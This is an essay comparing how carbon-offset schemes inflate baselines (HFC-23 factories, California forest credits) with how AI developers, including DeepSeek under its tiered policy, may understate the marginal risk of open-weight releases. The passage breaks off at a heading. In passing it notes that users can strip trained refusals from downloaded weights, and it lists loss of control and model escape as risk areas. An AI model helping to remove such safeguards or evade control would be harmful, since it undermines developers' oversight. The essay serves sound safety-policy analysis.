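# What carbon offset disputes teach about claims that an open-weight AI release adds little risk

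## What carbon credits and marginal risk claims both assert

A carbon credit, or offset, is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project claims to have avoided or removed. Companies and governments buy credits to count against their own emissions. An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Developers who publish weights increasingly argue that a release adds little risk, because people who want to do harm could already do it with other tools.

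Both claims compare the world as it is with an alternative that never happened. A seller of carbon credits has to estimate how much greenhouse gas would have entered the air without the project, and an AI developer has to estimate how much risk there would have been without the release. The alternative is called the counterfactual, and the estimate of it, against which people measure the project or release, is called the baseline. Nobody can observe the counterfactual to check whether the baseline was right.

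Offset markets have had this difficulty for more than two decades, and their record is poor. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research, found that the most widely used programmes overestimate their effect on the climate, often by a factor of five to ten or more. How much of that record applies to AI depends first on how similar the two claims are.

### How a carbon credit is made

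The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme created under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, set the pattern for most later schemes. The treaty limited industrialised countries' emissions, and the CDM let those countries meet part of their limits by paying for cuts in developing countries. In an example from Romm and colleagues, Germany must cut its emissions by 100 million tonnes. It funds a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that saves 10 million tonnes, so it has to cut only 90 million at home. If Cambodia would have built the plant anyway, Germany emits 10 million tonnes more than its limit allows and nobody else emits any less.

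UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle* sets out seven steps (the UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, whose secretariat supports the scheme). The developer first writes a design document, using approved methods for the baseline and for monitoring. The host country's government approves the project. A private auditor accredited by the scheme then checks the design against the rules (validation), and the CDM's Executive Board registers the project. From then on the developer runs the project and measures its actual emissions. An auditor periodically reviews those measurements and certifies the reduction (verification), and the Board issues one credit per certified tonne. The developer can then sell the credits. Buyer and seller settle the price between themselves, and UNFCCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that the secretariat has no information on it.

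Under the UNFCCC's *Decision 15/CP.7*, the developer selects the auditor and contracts with it. Unless a government involved in the project or at least three Board members ask for a review, registration becomes final eight weeks after the Board receives the request, and the issuance of credits becomes final after 15 days. A review of issuance can cover only fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the auditor, so a Board member who doubts an honest but generous baseline has to object before registration is final.

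The same decision defines the baseline as the scenario that "reasonably represents" the emissions that would occur without the project. The developer establishes it, and picks the approach that seems most appropriate from three options:

- the site's existing or historical emissions;
- the emissions of a technology that would be an economically attractive investment;
- the average emissions of similar projects from the previous five years, counting only those whose performance puts them in the top fifth of their category.

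The developer must justify the choice of baseline and make it in a "transparent and conservative manner", taking uncertainty into account. The baseline may also assume that emissions would have risen above today's level, if the host country's circumstances warrant it. These options can give quite different numbers for the same site.

Monitoring helps measure a project's actual emissions, but it can't measure the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without the project. An inspector can read a fuel meter, test its accuracy and interview the staff. But the auditor also has to certify an amount of reductions that would not have occurred without the project, and for this relies mainly on the calculation method in the developer's own registered document.

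### What additionality requires

Additionality means that a reduction in emissions would not have happened without the revenue from credits. Under the UNFCCC's legal test, a project is additional if emissions fall below what they would have been without it. The UNFCCC's public guidance adds that the project itself must be one that would not occur under the baseline scenario.

It is easy to mistake a real reduction for an additional one. Suppose a factory replaces an old boiler and burns less coal. The coal savings are real and measurable. But if the fuel savings would have covered the cost of the new boiler, the owner would have bought it anyway, and a credit for the savings certifies a reduction that would have happened without the credit. When a buyer then uses that credit to justify emitting a tonne, total emissions go up.

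The test therefore depends partly on the developer's motive. Under the CDM, a developer who starts work before publishing the design document must notify the authorities within six months of starting, as part of showing that the CDM's benefits were a decisive factor in the decision to go ahead. The dated form is some evidence, but it cannot establish what the developer would have done without the CDM, and the developer knows far more about that than any auditor. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, examined the CDM in 2008 and concluded that it is "impossible to know with certainty whether any given project is ...", as quoted by Romm and colleagues.

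A project can also fail by pushing emissions elsewhere instead of preventing them, which is called leakage. If a scheme pays one landowner to leave a forest standing, timber companies may buy their logs from the next valley. The CDM's rules require a deduction for leakage, but only when it is measurable and attributable to the project.

### The main schemes

Romm and colleagues count about 5.2 billion credits issued by the large registries. The CDM accounts for 2.4 billion of them, a sister scheme among industrialised countries for 0.9 billion, and the four largest independent registries for 1.9 billion.

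Governments decided in Belém in November 2025 to shut down the CDM, which had by then registered 7,830 projects and issued more than 2,457 million credits, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2026). Developers could request new credits until 30 June 2026, and the registry will process its last transactions on 31 December 2026. A successor under the Paris Agreement is replacing the CDM, and Oxford's Smith School considers its methods more robust.

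Voluntary registries serve buyers with no legal duty to offset, typically companies that have promised to reach net zero. The largest is Verra. Its programme, the Verified Carbon Standard, dates from 2006 and reached its fifth version in December 2025. Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025) says the programme aims, among other things, for buyers to recognise its credits as "real, additional, and permanent". *Verra Wins ICVCM Approval for VCS Version 5* (September 2026), on the trade site CarbonCredits.com, put the total at about 1.3 billion credits from 2,579 projects in 132 countries. Verra's *Registration and Issuance Process* sets out a route to a credit much like the CDM's. A developer lists a project, has an approved auditor validate it, registers it and then requests credits.

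California runs its own compliance programme. The state caps the emissions of large polluters and lets them use offset credits to meet 6% of what they owe between 2026 and 2030. Officials designed the programme to avoid the CDM's quality problems, but Romm and colleagues report that researchers have still found large-scale over-crediting, meaning that the programme issued credits for more tonnes of emissions than were actually avoided. Most of California's credits come from changes in how landowners manage forests.

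### Open-weight release and marginal risk

A developer who keeps a model closed runs it on servers under its own control, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter users' requests and cut off accounts. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the standard account of the difference, counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the training data and code stay private and even if a licence, which malicious users can ignore, forbids certain uses.

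"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" lists five properties that set open models apart: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run the model locally, the developer's inability to withdraw it, and weak monitoring of its use. Of these, customisation matters most for safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals away.

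A developer therefore cannot take back a release, and deciding whether to release requires some measure of the risk. One candidate is absolute risk, the total risk in the world after the release. Kapoor and colleagues instead proposed marginal risk, the additional risk that society faces because of open models, relative to existing technologies, closed models or some other point of reference. The reason is that it would be unfair to attribute a harm to a new model if people could already cause that harm without it.

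Their leading example comes from biology. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and the same information is on the public internet. One researcher tallies the model's accurate answers and reports a danger. Another subtracts what a web search would have turned up and reports almost none. The two may agree about everything the model can do and differ only on the baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues thought that a good deal of the quarrel over open models was of this kind. They set out six steps for an analysis of any particular misuse:

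1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who that someone is and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency are different threats.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm society faces without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Establish what already holds the harm in check, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Ask what open models add to steps 2 and 3. They may duplicate what Wikipedia offers, or run into filters that work equally well on text from a human and from a machine, or open up something new.
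5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Consider how defences could adapt, including with the help of open models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the analysis takes for granted about future capabilities, costs and attackers.

Steps 2 and 3 establish the baseline, and step 4 subtracts it. Step 5 differs because it lets an analyst count defences that no one has put in place yet. A low estimate that relies on step 5 therefore depends on a forecast of future defences as well as a counterfactual.

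The method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes automatically, because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, attackers had already used such software for years, and defenders could use it too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a specific person on a laptop, and guardrails on an open model are easy to get around. Both judgments date from February 2024 and describe the models of that time, so the first in particular doesn't show how much a model can help an attacker today.

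They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. The framework thus began as a way to check warnings about open models. A developer who cites it to support a claim of low risk is using it for a different purpose, and that claim depends almost entirely on how well steps 2 and 3 are done.

Kapoor and colleagues state two limits of their framework that matter for marginal risk claims. It covers known kinds of misuse but not dangers that nobody has thought of. It is also an incomplete guide to whether to release a model, because it does not weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release or the downsides of holding back. They also leave the choice of baseline open. An analyst may compare a release with the status quo or with a hypothetical, such as the same model behind a monitored interface. The analyst may also use a rolling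 baseline, which moves up with every model that others release, or a fixed one, which is tied to a set date or a world without AI models.

### The shared arithmetic

Each claim comes down to a subtraction:

Credits = (baseline emissions − actual emissions) × (1 − leakage)

Marginal risk = risk with release − baseline risk

The first formula simplifies the CDM's rule, under which an auditor subtracts actual emissions from baseline emissions and adjusts for leakage. Writing leakage as a share is closer to California's practice of assuming a 20% rate for its forest projects.

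In a hypothetical forest project, the developer claims that logging would have released 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide without the project. With the project, emissions are 60,000 tonnes, so it earns 40,000 credits, ignoring leakage. If the true baseline was 70,000 tonnes, because the owner would have logged less than the design document assumed, the project avoided only 10,000 tonnes and 30,000 of its credits represent no reduction. If buyers emit an extra 40,000 tonnes because they hold those credits, total emissions are 30,000 tonnes higher than if nobody had traded.

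The baseline in this example was about 43% too high, but the credits came out at four times the real reduction. Credits are calculated by subtracting actual emissions from the baseline, so they are overstated by the full baseline error, and the real reduction can be much smaller than either number. An error of a given size therefore inflates credits proportionally more when the project does less. With the same error of 30,000 tonnes, a project that really avoided 60,000 tonnes would earn 90,000 credits, a third of which would represent no reduction. If the true baseline in the original example was 60,000 tonnes, the project changed nothing and none of its credits represent a reduction.

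An error in the leakage estimate multiplies any error already there. If the scheme deducts 20% for leakage and the true figure is also 20%, the project gets 32,000 credits for 8,000 tonnes of real reductions, so the ratio is still four to one. If true leakage is 60%, the project gets the same 32,000 credits for 4,000 tonnes, and the ratio is eight to one.

Suppose an index of risk stands at 12 after a developer releases a model. (The index is a convenience, since risk has no agreed unit like the tonne.) The developer estimates that the baseline, the risk without the release, is 11 and reports an added risk of 1. If the true baseline is 6, the release added 6. The developer's figure for risk after the release was accurate, and an evaluator who tested the model for months would have found nothing wrong with it, because the error is entirely in the baseline. Absolute risk is 12 under either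 baseline, which makes it harder to distort in this way, but it doesn't show how much of that risk the developer caused.

In both examples the claimant gained from a baseline that was too high, meaning one that made the world without them look worse than it would have been. A credit seller wants a large difference, and each extra tonne in the baseline adds one credit, before leakage. An AI developer wants a small difference but subtracts in the opposite order, so each extra point in the baseline takes one point off the reported risk. Even a sincere claimant has a reason to find the highest of several defensible baselines the most convincing. Competition can have the same effect without anyone adjusting a number. Romm and colleagues cite a 2001 warning that carbon offset developers would choose the projects "whose accomplishments are easiest to exaggerate".

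On substitution the two part ways. The substitution rate is the share of an activity that others would have supplied anyway. For a forest project it shows up as leakage, when other landowners supply the logs that this one holds back. For a model release it shows up in the baseline, when other developers would have published something equally useful to an attacker. A simple model puts both on the same footing. Call the substitution rate *s*, and let the risk index be 6 in a world with neither this model nor any substitute for it:

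Real reduction = (true baseline emissions − actual emissions) × (1 − *s*)

Marginal risk = (12 − 6) × (1 − *s*)

If *s* is zero, the release adds the full 6 points. The developer's figure of 1 requires *s* to be five sixths. A developer who puts the baseline at 11 is therefore implicitly claiming that rivals would have supplied five sixths of the added risk anyway. Tests of the developer's own model cannot settle that claim, because it is about rivals.

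The factor (1 − *s*) appears in both lines, but the credit seller wants it close to one and the AI developer wants it close to zero. The seller has to argue that when one timber supplier holds back, no other fills the gap, while the AI developer has to argue that another would. Either can be right, because timber and AI models are different markets with separate evidence. But a cautious regulator cannot use the same assumption in both cases. Assuming high substitution is cautious when counting forest credits but incautious when judging an AI release.

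## Baselines that claimants can raise, in refrigerant factories and DeepSeek's release tiers

In the hypothetical examples so far, a claimant estimated the baseline badly. Some claimants can also change the activity used to calculate the baseline. The best-known case in the carbon market involves HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant factories. A related problem could arise under the release policy that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published in December 2026, although DeepSeek's motives are different.

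### How HFC-23 became worth making

Factories make HCFC-22, a refrigerant used in air conditioners and a raw material for Teflon, by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride. A little of the HCFC-22 reacts further and becomes HFC-23, a gas with few uses, which factories in developing countries mostly let escape. The waste rate, meaning tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, was typically between 1.5% and 4%. It depends partly on how carefully the operator runs the process.

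The CDM counted each tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a factory that burned one tonne earned about 11,700 credits. Burning it requires little more than an incinerator. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* (2007) that credit buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion for HFC-23 reductions that cost less than €100 million to achieve. He also found that a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

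Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and could run at a waste rate of 1.5%. It would produce 150 tonnes of HFC-23, burn it and earn 1.755 million credits. If it lets the rate rise to 3%, it produces 300 tonnes and earns 3.51 million credits. At an assumed €10 per credit, the higher waste rate brings in an extra €17.6 million a year.

The factory burns the extra HFC-23, so the harm comes from the extra 1.755 million credits, which let buyers emit more in return for the destruction of gas that the factory would not otherwise have made. Making more refrigerant for the credits rather than for customers has the same effect.

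These projects passed the additionality test more clearly than most. Host countries did not require factories to destroy HFC-23, and destroying it earned nothing but credits, so hardly any factory would have bought an incinerator without the credits. Much of the HFC-23 they burned would otherwise have gone into the air. But an auditor could correctly find that a project was additional and still certify far too many credits, because the additionality test doesn't measure how much gas the factory would have made without them.

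### The cap on creditable waste

The officials who wrote the CDM's crediting method saw this coming. They based credits on two quantities that a factory could influence, and capped both. Leaving out small deductions, the formula was:

Credits = eligible HCFC-22 output × eligible waste rate × 11,700

Eligible output could not exceed the factory's highest annual production from 2000 to 2004, and factories without enough operating history from those years could not take part. The eligible waste rate could not exceed the factory's own historical rate or 3%, whichever was lower. A factory that exceeded either limit earned no credits for the extra gas.

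The caps removed the reward for going above the historical level but left a reward for staying at it. A factory with a 3% limit that improved its process and got down to 1.5% would lose half its credits. Operators would otherwise have a mild reason to cut waste, since HFC-23 uses up raw materials that could have become refrigerant, but under the CDM they would give up millions of euros by doing so.

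In *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011), the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider tested whether factories responded to this. He used the reports of refrigerant output and waste gas that factories had to file for successive periods to get their credits. Because of the caps, a factory could earn credits at some times and not at others, so Schneider could compare the same factory in both situations. Some factories produced HFC-23 at a lower rate when they could not claim credits for it than when they could. He concluded that the credits had increased refrigerant production or waste at some factories.

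A comparison within one factory rules out differences in equipment between factories as an explanation. Other explanations remain possible, because operators also change temperatures, catalysts and production schedules for ordinary reasons. But those changes would not usually coincide with the dates when a factory became eligible for credits.

The CDM's Executive Board revised the method in November 2011 and lowered the ceiling on the waste rate from 3% to 1%. At the factory in the example, this change cuts the maximum from 3.51 million to 1.17 million credits, and the operator no longer gains from running at 3% instead of 1.5%. An operator who could get below 1% would still lose credits by doing so.

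### Russia, and the European ban

Russian factories earned credits through Joint Implementation, the CDM's counterpart for industrialised countries. Its rules let a host country that met certain conditions approve projects and issue credits itself, with little international oversight. Russia's emissions had fallen far below its Kyoto limit after the Soviet economy collapsed, so it had spare allowances to turn into credits and little reason to avoid issuing too many.

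*Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015), by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, examined all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more potent gas used in electrical equipment. It compared each plant's waste gas in the years when extra waste earned nothing with the years when it earned credits. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits.

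There were only a handful of these projects, so the study can't show how often factories in general would do this. It is quite strong evidence about caps, because the plants stayed the same and their behaviour changed after their potential earnings did. Without an effective cap, the baseline was in practice whatever the plant chose to produce that year. The CDM's caps were too generous, but they tied the baseline to past years, which operators could no longer change.

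The European Union dealt with the problem by restricting which credits buyers could use. Its emissions trading system was the largest market for CDM credits, and in June 2011 the European Commission adopted a regulation that barred companies from using HFC-23 credits in it from 2013. The ban also covered credits for nitrous oxide from factories making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. Regulators did not have to work out which credits were genuine, but the ban excluded genuine credits too. Governments later addressed HFC-23 more directly in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires countries that join it to destroy the gas from their factories as far as practicable, with no need to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

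### DeepSeek's release tiers

DeepSeek offers its models through its website and programming interface (API), and as downloadable weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. Cheng (程, 2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy treats the hosted service and the weights as separate releases. Clearing a model for one therefore does not clear it for the other (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

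DeepSeek assesses each model in four risk areas:

- cyberattacks, mainly large-scale ones;
- chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is that a model makes them easier to design, obtain or use;
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception of large groups or of powerful decision-makers;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

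In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek's filters run on its own servers and do not come with downloaded weights, so if DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it tests the model again with those filters off. This test is sensible, but it leaves in place the model's trained refusals, which users can also remove.

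The results go into a comparison with two sets of reference models. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes them as the strongest open models that people can currently download and the world's leading models behind controlled interfaces. DeepSeek ranks a new model separately in each area, so a mediocre overall score can't hide a model that leads in cyberattacks. The ranking puts it in one of three tiers:

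- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its normal assessment.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is weaker than the leading controlled models. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which checks how close the model comes to a level of danger that the company treats as unacceptable. It must also apply its safeguards strictly, with priority for those that still work after release, complete the tests without filters, consider releasing in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee.
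- **L3:** the model matches or beats the leading controlled models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless a red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company records that margin internally. The committee must approve this too.

The red lines follow a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation that has also evaluated a DeepSeek model. Guancha's (观察者网) *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports five red lines across the four areas. Each describes a danger by where the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which capability makes it possible. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with that release. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's options include pausing, switching to another version of the model or removing the dangerous capability.

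The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the company's safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that L2 and L3 models both need the committee's approval.

It is unclear whether the policy still stands in this form. Guancha noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, and based its report on copies that social media users had saved. Guancha gave no reason for the removal. A day later, ChinaTechNews described the policy as if it were in force.

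### How the bar rises

The border between L1 and L2 is a rolling baseline that depends on the strongest open-weight model at the time of the assessment. It rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, and it almost never falls, because nobody can recall published weights.

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 100 on an index of cyberattack capability, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 104. The new model is L2, so DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval. Then a rival publishes a model that scores 110. DeepSeek's model is now L1, so DeepSeek can release it after a normal assessment, even though the model is just as capable as before and the world is more dangerous.

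Suppose developers make twelve releases, each 5% above the last. The index rises 80% in total (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). The table compares what each release appears to add when the baseline is the previous release or the starting point.

| Release | Index after release | Added, rolling baseline | Added, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 105.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 110.3 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
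| 6 | 134.0 | 6.4 | 34.0 |
| 9 | 155.1 | 7.4 | 55.1 |
| 12 | 179.6 | 8.6 | 79.6 |

With a rolling baseline, every developer can truthfully report an increase of 5%, so a regulator that objected only to increases above 10% would object to none of them. With a fixed baseline, it would object from the second release on.

If DeepSeek made all twelve releases itself, its policy would require a red-line analysis for each, because each would beat the strongest open model and so be at least L2. A true L1 release can't raise the baseline, because by definition it is weaker than the strongest open model. But the policy has a gap when other developers make the releases. DeepSeek could then follow each one with a slightly weaker model and eventually publish one that scores 179 without ever doing a red-line analysis, because all of its own releases would be L1.

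Measurement error could create a second gap. If DeepSeek's tests can't reliably detect a difference of 5%, a model that is 5% stronger than the best open model may test as slightly weaker and pass as L1. Once public, it becomes the new reference. A few such errors in a row would raise the baseline without anyone noticing. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, so a lot depends on how its staff treat close calls.

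The border between L2 and L3 also moves, and the rolling baseline is harder to defend there. Suppose DeepSeek's model scores 120 and the best closed model scores 118, which puts DeepSeek's in L3. Another developer then launches a closed model that scores 130 and is available only behind filters and monitoring. DeepSeek's model drops to L2, and the requirements for publishing its weights become looser, even though the new closed model helps an attacker who wants to work unobserved much less than a download would.

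A red-line analysis can stop the ratchet because it tests whether a model comes too close to a stated danger, whatever rivals have published. For L2 and L3 models, the policy combines a relative test with an absolute one. This is a strength, and tight enough caps under the CDM would have restrained the factories in the same way. The remaining weakness is that outsiders can't see the safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally. DeepSeek has also not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. It does promise that each model card (the document that accompanies a release) will state which risks it assessed, what it found and why it decided to publish.

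The policy also deals with accumulation more directly. Cheng lists five things that DeepSeek must record when it estimates a risk: how severe it is, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, the release's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. Few marginal risk claims include the cumulative contribution. An honest estimate of it would show the 80% that the individual comparisons miss. But DeepSeek only has to record it. The tier still depends on the comparison with other models, so a large cumulative figure would not by itself move a model from L1 to L2.

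One fix would be to tie the reference to a date, as the CDM did with its factories. DeepSeek could define L1 as weaker than the strongest open-weight model of December 2026. No later release, by DeepSeek or anyone else, could then raise the threshold. The drawback is that within a year or two nearly every new model would exceed it and need a red-line analysis, including models that add nothing to what people can already download.

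### Why DeepSeek's motive differs from the factories'

The factories made extra waste gas to get paid for destroying it. Nobody pays DeepSeek for extra risk, and it has no evident reason to make a model better at helping attackers so that the next one passes more easily. It wants models that are better at programming and reasoning, but those skills also help with cyberattacks, so ordinary competition raises the baseline as a side effect. Much of the rise will come from rivals that DeepSeek doesn't control, whereas each factory set its own waste rate.

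This makes DeepSeek less blameworthy than the factories, but it doesn't make the ratchet easier to stop. The factories had little reason to make extra HFC-23 once credits stopped paying for it. An AI developer has good commercial reasons to build more capable models whether or not its release policy uses a rolling baseline, so a better policy could only change which models it publishes. The policy is also voluntary. Liu (刘, 2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly carry out such commitments, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

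### Baselines before and after AI

The same choice comes up across the industry. Jide Alaga and Michael Chen name the two options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. DeepSeek's L1 test uses a post-AI baseline restricted to open-weight models.

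Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' published safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Two developers can therefore both report a small marginal risk and mean different things. One may mean that its model helps an attacker little more than a search engine and a textbook would, while the other may mean that its model helps little more than a rival's, which could already help a great deal. The second claim can be true of every model on the market while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level, which Alaga and Chen see as the main danger of a shift towards post-AI baselines. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it gets too high.

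Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a similar concern in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They warn against measuring a new model only against earlier releases, because small increases in risk can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at once. Both warnings concern how a rule would work over time, and neither depends on showing that risk has already built up in this way. The Russian plants are useful evidence because they show what happened in an actual market when a baseline could rise with the activity it was meant to measure. But the plant managers had a direct financial incentive, so their case is weak evidence of how fast an AI baseline would drift.

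California has written a version of the pre-AI baseline into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

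- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition then excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get that information in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model like those DeepSeek and its rivals build.) A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website to show that its model's answers add nothing, but under this exclusion it cannot point to another company's model, even the strongest open-weight model, which sets the bar for DeepSeek's L1.

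This blocks the ratchet for information, but the exclusion is narrower than a general pre-AI baseline. It does not cover a model escaping control or carrying out cyberattacks itself, because these are actions rather than information. In those cases, the developer has to rely on the words "materially contribute". It could argue that its model contributes nothing material when an equally capable one is free to download, which would bring back the post-AI baseline. The exclusion can also grow, because if someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, the answer arguably becomes available from a source other than a foundation model. The law also regulates disclosure, so a developer that finds a catastrophic risk has to explain how it deals with that risk but does not automatically lose the right to publish.

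### What a rolling baseline gets right

A fixed baseline also has a serious fault, because it attributes existing risk to each new release. Suppose that after the twelfth release in the table, a small company publishes a thirteenth model that is no more capable than the twelfth. It adds 79.6 points when measured from the start, but roughly nothing when measured from the day before. The second figure is the better guide to what would happen if the company withheld the model. Attackers would use the twelfth model instead, while researchers and defenders would lose whatever the thirteenth offered them.

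The fault gets worse when people add the figures up. The twelve rolling figures sum to 79.6 points, exactly how far the index has risen, because each one starts where the last one stopped. The twelve fixed figures sum to about 471 points, nearly six times the real increase, because each one also counts the rise from all earlier releases. The rolling baseline is the accurate way to divide responsibility among developers, but it fails when each developer looks only at its own figure and nobody adds them up.

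A pre-AI baseline also gets harder to measure over time. To estimate how much a model helps a novice, an evaluator would want a comparison group with only the tools of 2023. But by late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and models wrote some of what search engines find. Even without a chatbot, the comparison group would still have today's internet and habits, and the evaluator can't easily restore those of 2023. Comparing a model with the best current open one is much simpler, since anyone can download the open model and run the same tests.

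Neither baseline is enough on its own to decide whether a release is acceptable. Suppose a government sets a limit of 50 points above the start. The first eight releases pass, but the ninth takes the index to 155.1 and breaks the limit. Its developer can fairly say that it adds only 7.4 points, less than a seventh of the total rise, and that the other eight used most of the allowance. But if the government accepts that argument, it must also accept it from the tenth developer, and the limit no longer restricts anyone. A developer that wants others to believe its low-risk claim should therefore publish both the rolling figure, which shows what its release adds, and the fixed figure, which shows how much room is left under the limit.

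## Choosing what to compare with, in California's forest credits and OpenAI's gpt-oss

DeepSeek's L1 test uses a baseline that rises over time. A fixed baseline can also mislead if it is based on forests or models that are a poor match for the one being assessed. California's forest programme has this problem because it compares each forest with a regional average. OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2025, when it had to decide which other models to compare with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was about to publish.

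### How California credits a forest

The California Air Resources Board (CARB) is the state agency that runs the offset programme. Most of its credits go to "improved forest management", which means practices that keep more carbon in the trees, such as waiting longer between harvests. The owner doesn't have to wait for any new growth to get paid. In the first reporting period, CARB gives the project credits for carbon that is already there:

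Upfront credits = carbon in the forest at the start − average carbon in the baseline over 100 years

CARB then deducts for leakage and other risks. The baseline here is an amount of carbon left standing, so the owner gains from a low one, which assumes that they would otherwise have cut down more trees.

To set the baseline, the owner models a century of logging without the project. According to CARB's *California's Compliance Offset Program* (2021), the model must account for legal and financial constraints such as logging rules and timber revenue, and an independent verifier checks it. If a forest holds more carbon than is typical, its baseline also cannot average less than "common practice", the average carbon per acre in similar types of forest across the region. This minimum stops owners from claiming they would have cleared everything. CARB calculates common practice from the US Forest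 Service's survey plots.

In practice, the floor determines how many credits a project gets. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of the projects it analysed had baselines within 5% of common practice. One project's documents describe using an optimisation method to get as close to the floor as possible. It is hard to believe that nearly all the owners planned to log that much or more, though some may have. Upfront credits made up about 63% of the offset credits California had issued by September 2020, so the way CARB calculates the averages affects a large share of the state's credits.

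### An accurate average can still overpay

The Southern Cascades region, which runs from near the Pacific coast to the foothills of the Sierra Nevada, has more offset projects than any other region in the programme. CARB's average for mixed conifer forest there, 121.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, combines three districts with different climates. Forests in the wet western district average 150.5 tonnes per acre, and those in the two drier districts average 120.6 and 100.6.

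An ordinary forest in the western district therefore stores 28.7 tonnes per acre more than the regional average, only because it gets more rain. An owner with 10,000 acres could claim about 287,000 credits before deductions, worth about $3.9 million at the $13.67 per credit that Badgley and colleagues use. The owner would have to commit to keeping the carbon in place for 100 years, but if it was going to stay there anyway, the owner wouldn't have to manage the forest any differently.

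Such errors don't cancel out, because the programme is voluntary. Suppose the wet half of a region's forest holds 150 tonnes per acre and the dry half holds 100, so the average is 125. Using that average overstates what the wet half should earn by as much as it understates what the dry half should earn. The total would come out right if every owner had to take part and those below the average had to pay. But owners of wet forest have a reason to join and owners of dry forest don't, so nothing offsets the overpayments.

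Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a scheme attracts the applicants whom its rules overpay. It can happen without anyone lying. The owner may report the trees accurately, and the verifier may measure them and confirm the number. The owner may not know that the average is a poor match.

Of the 74 projects Badgley and colleagues studied, 72 started with more carbon than common practice. This is weak evidence of adverse selection, because CARB meant to attract carbon-rich forests and protect them from logging. The projects' locations are better evidence. In the Southern Cascades, they cluster in the wet western district, where an ordinary forest holds more carbon than the regional average.

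### How many credits were affected

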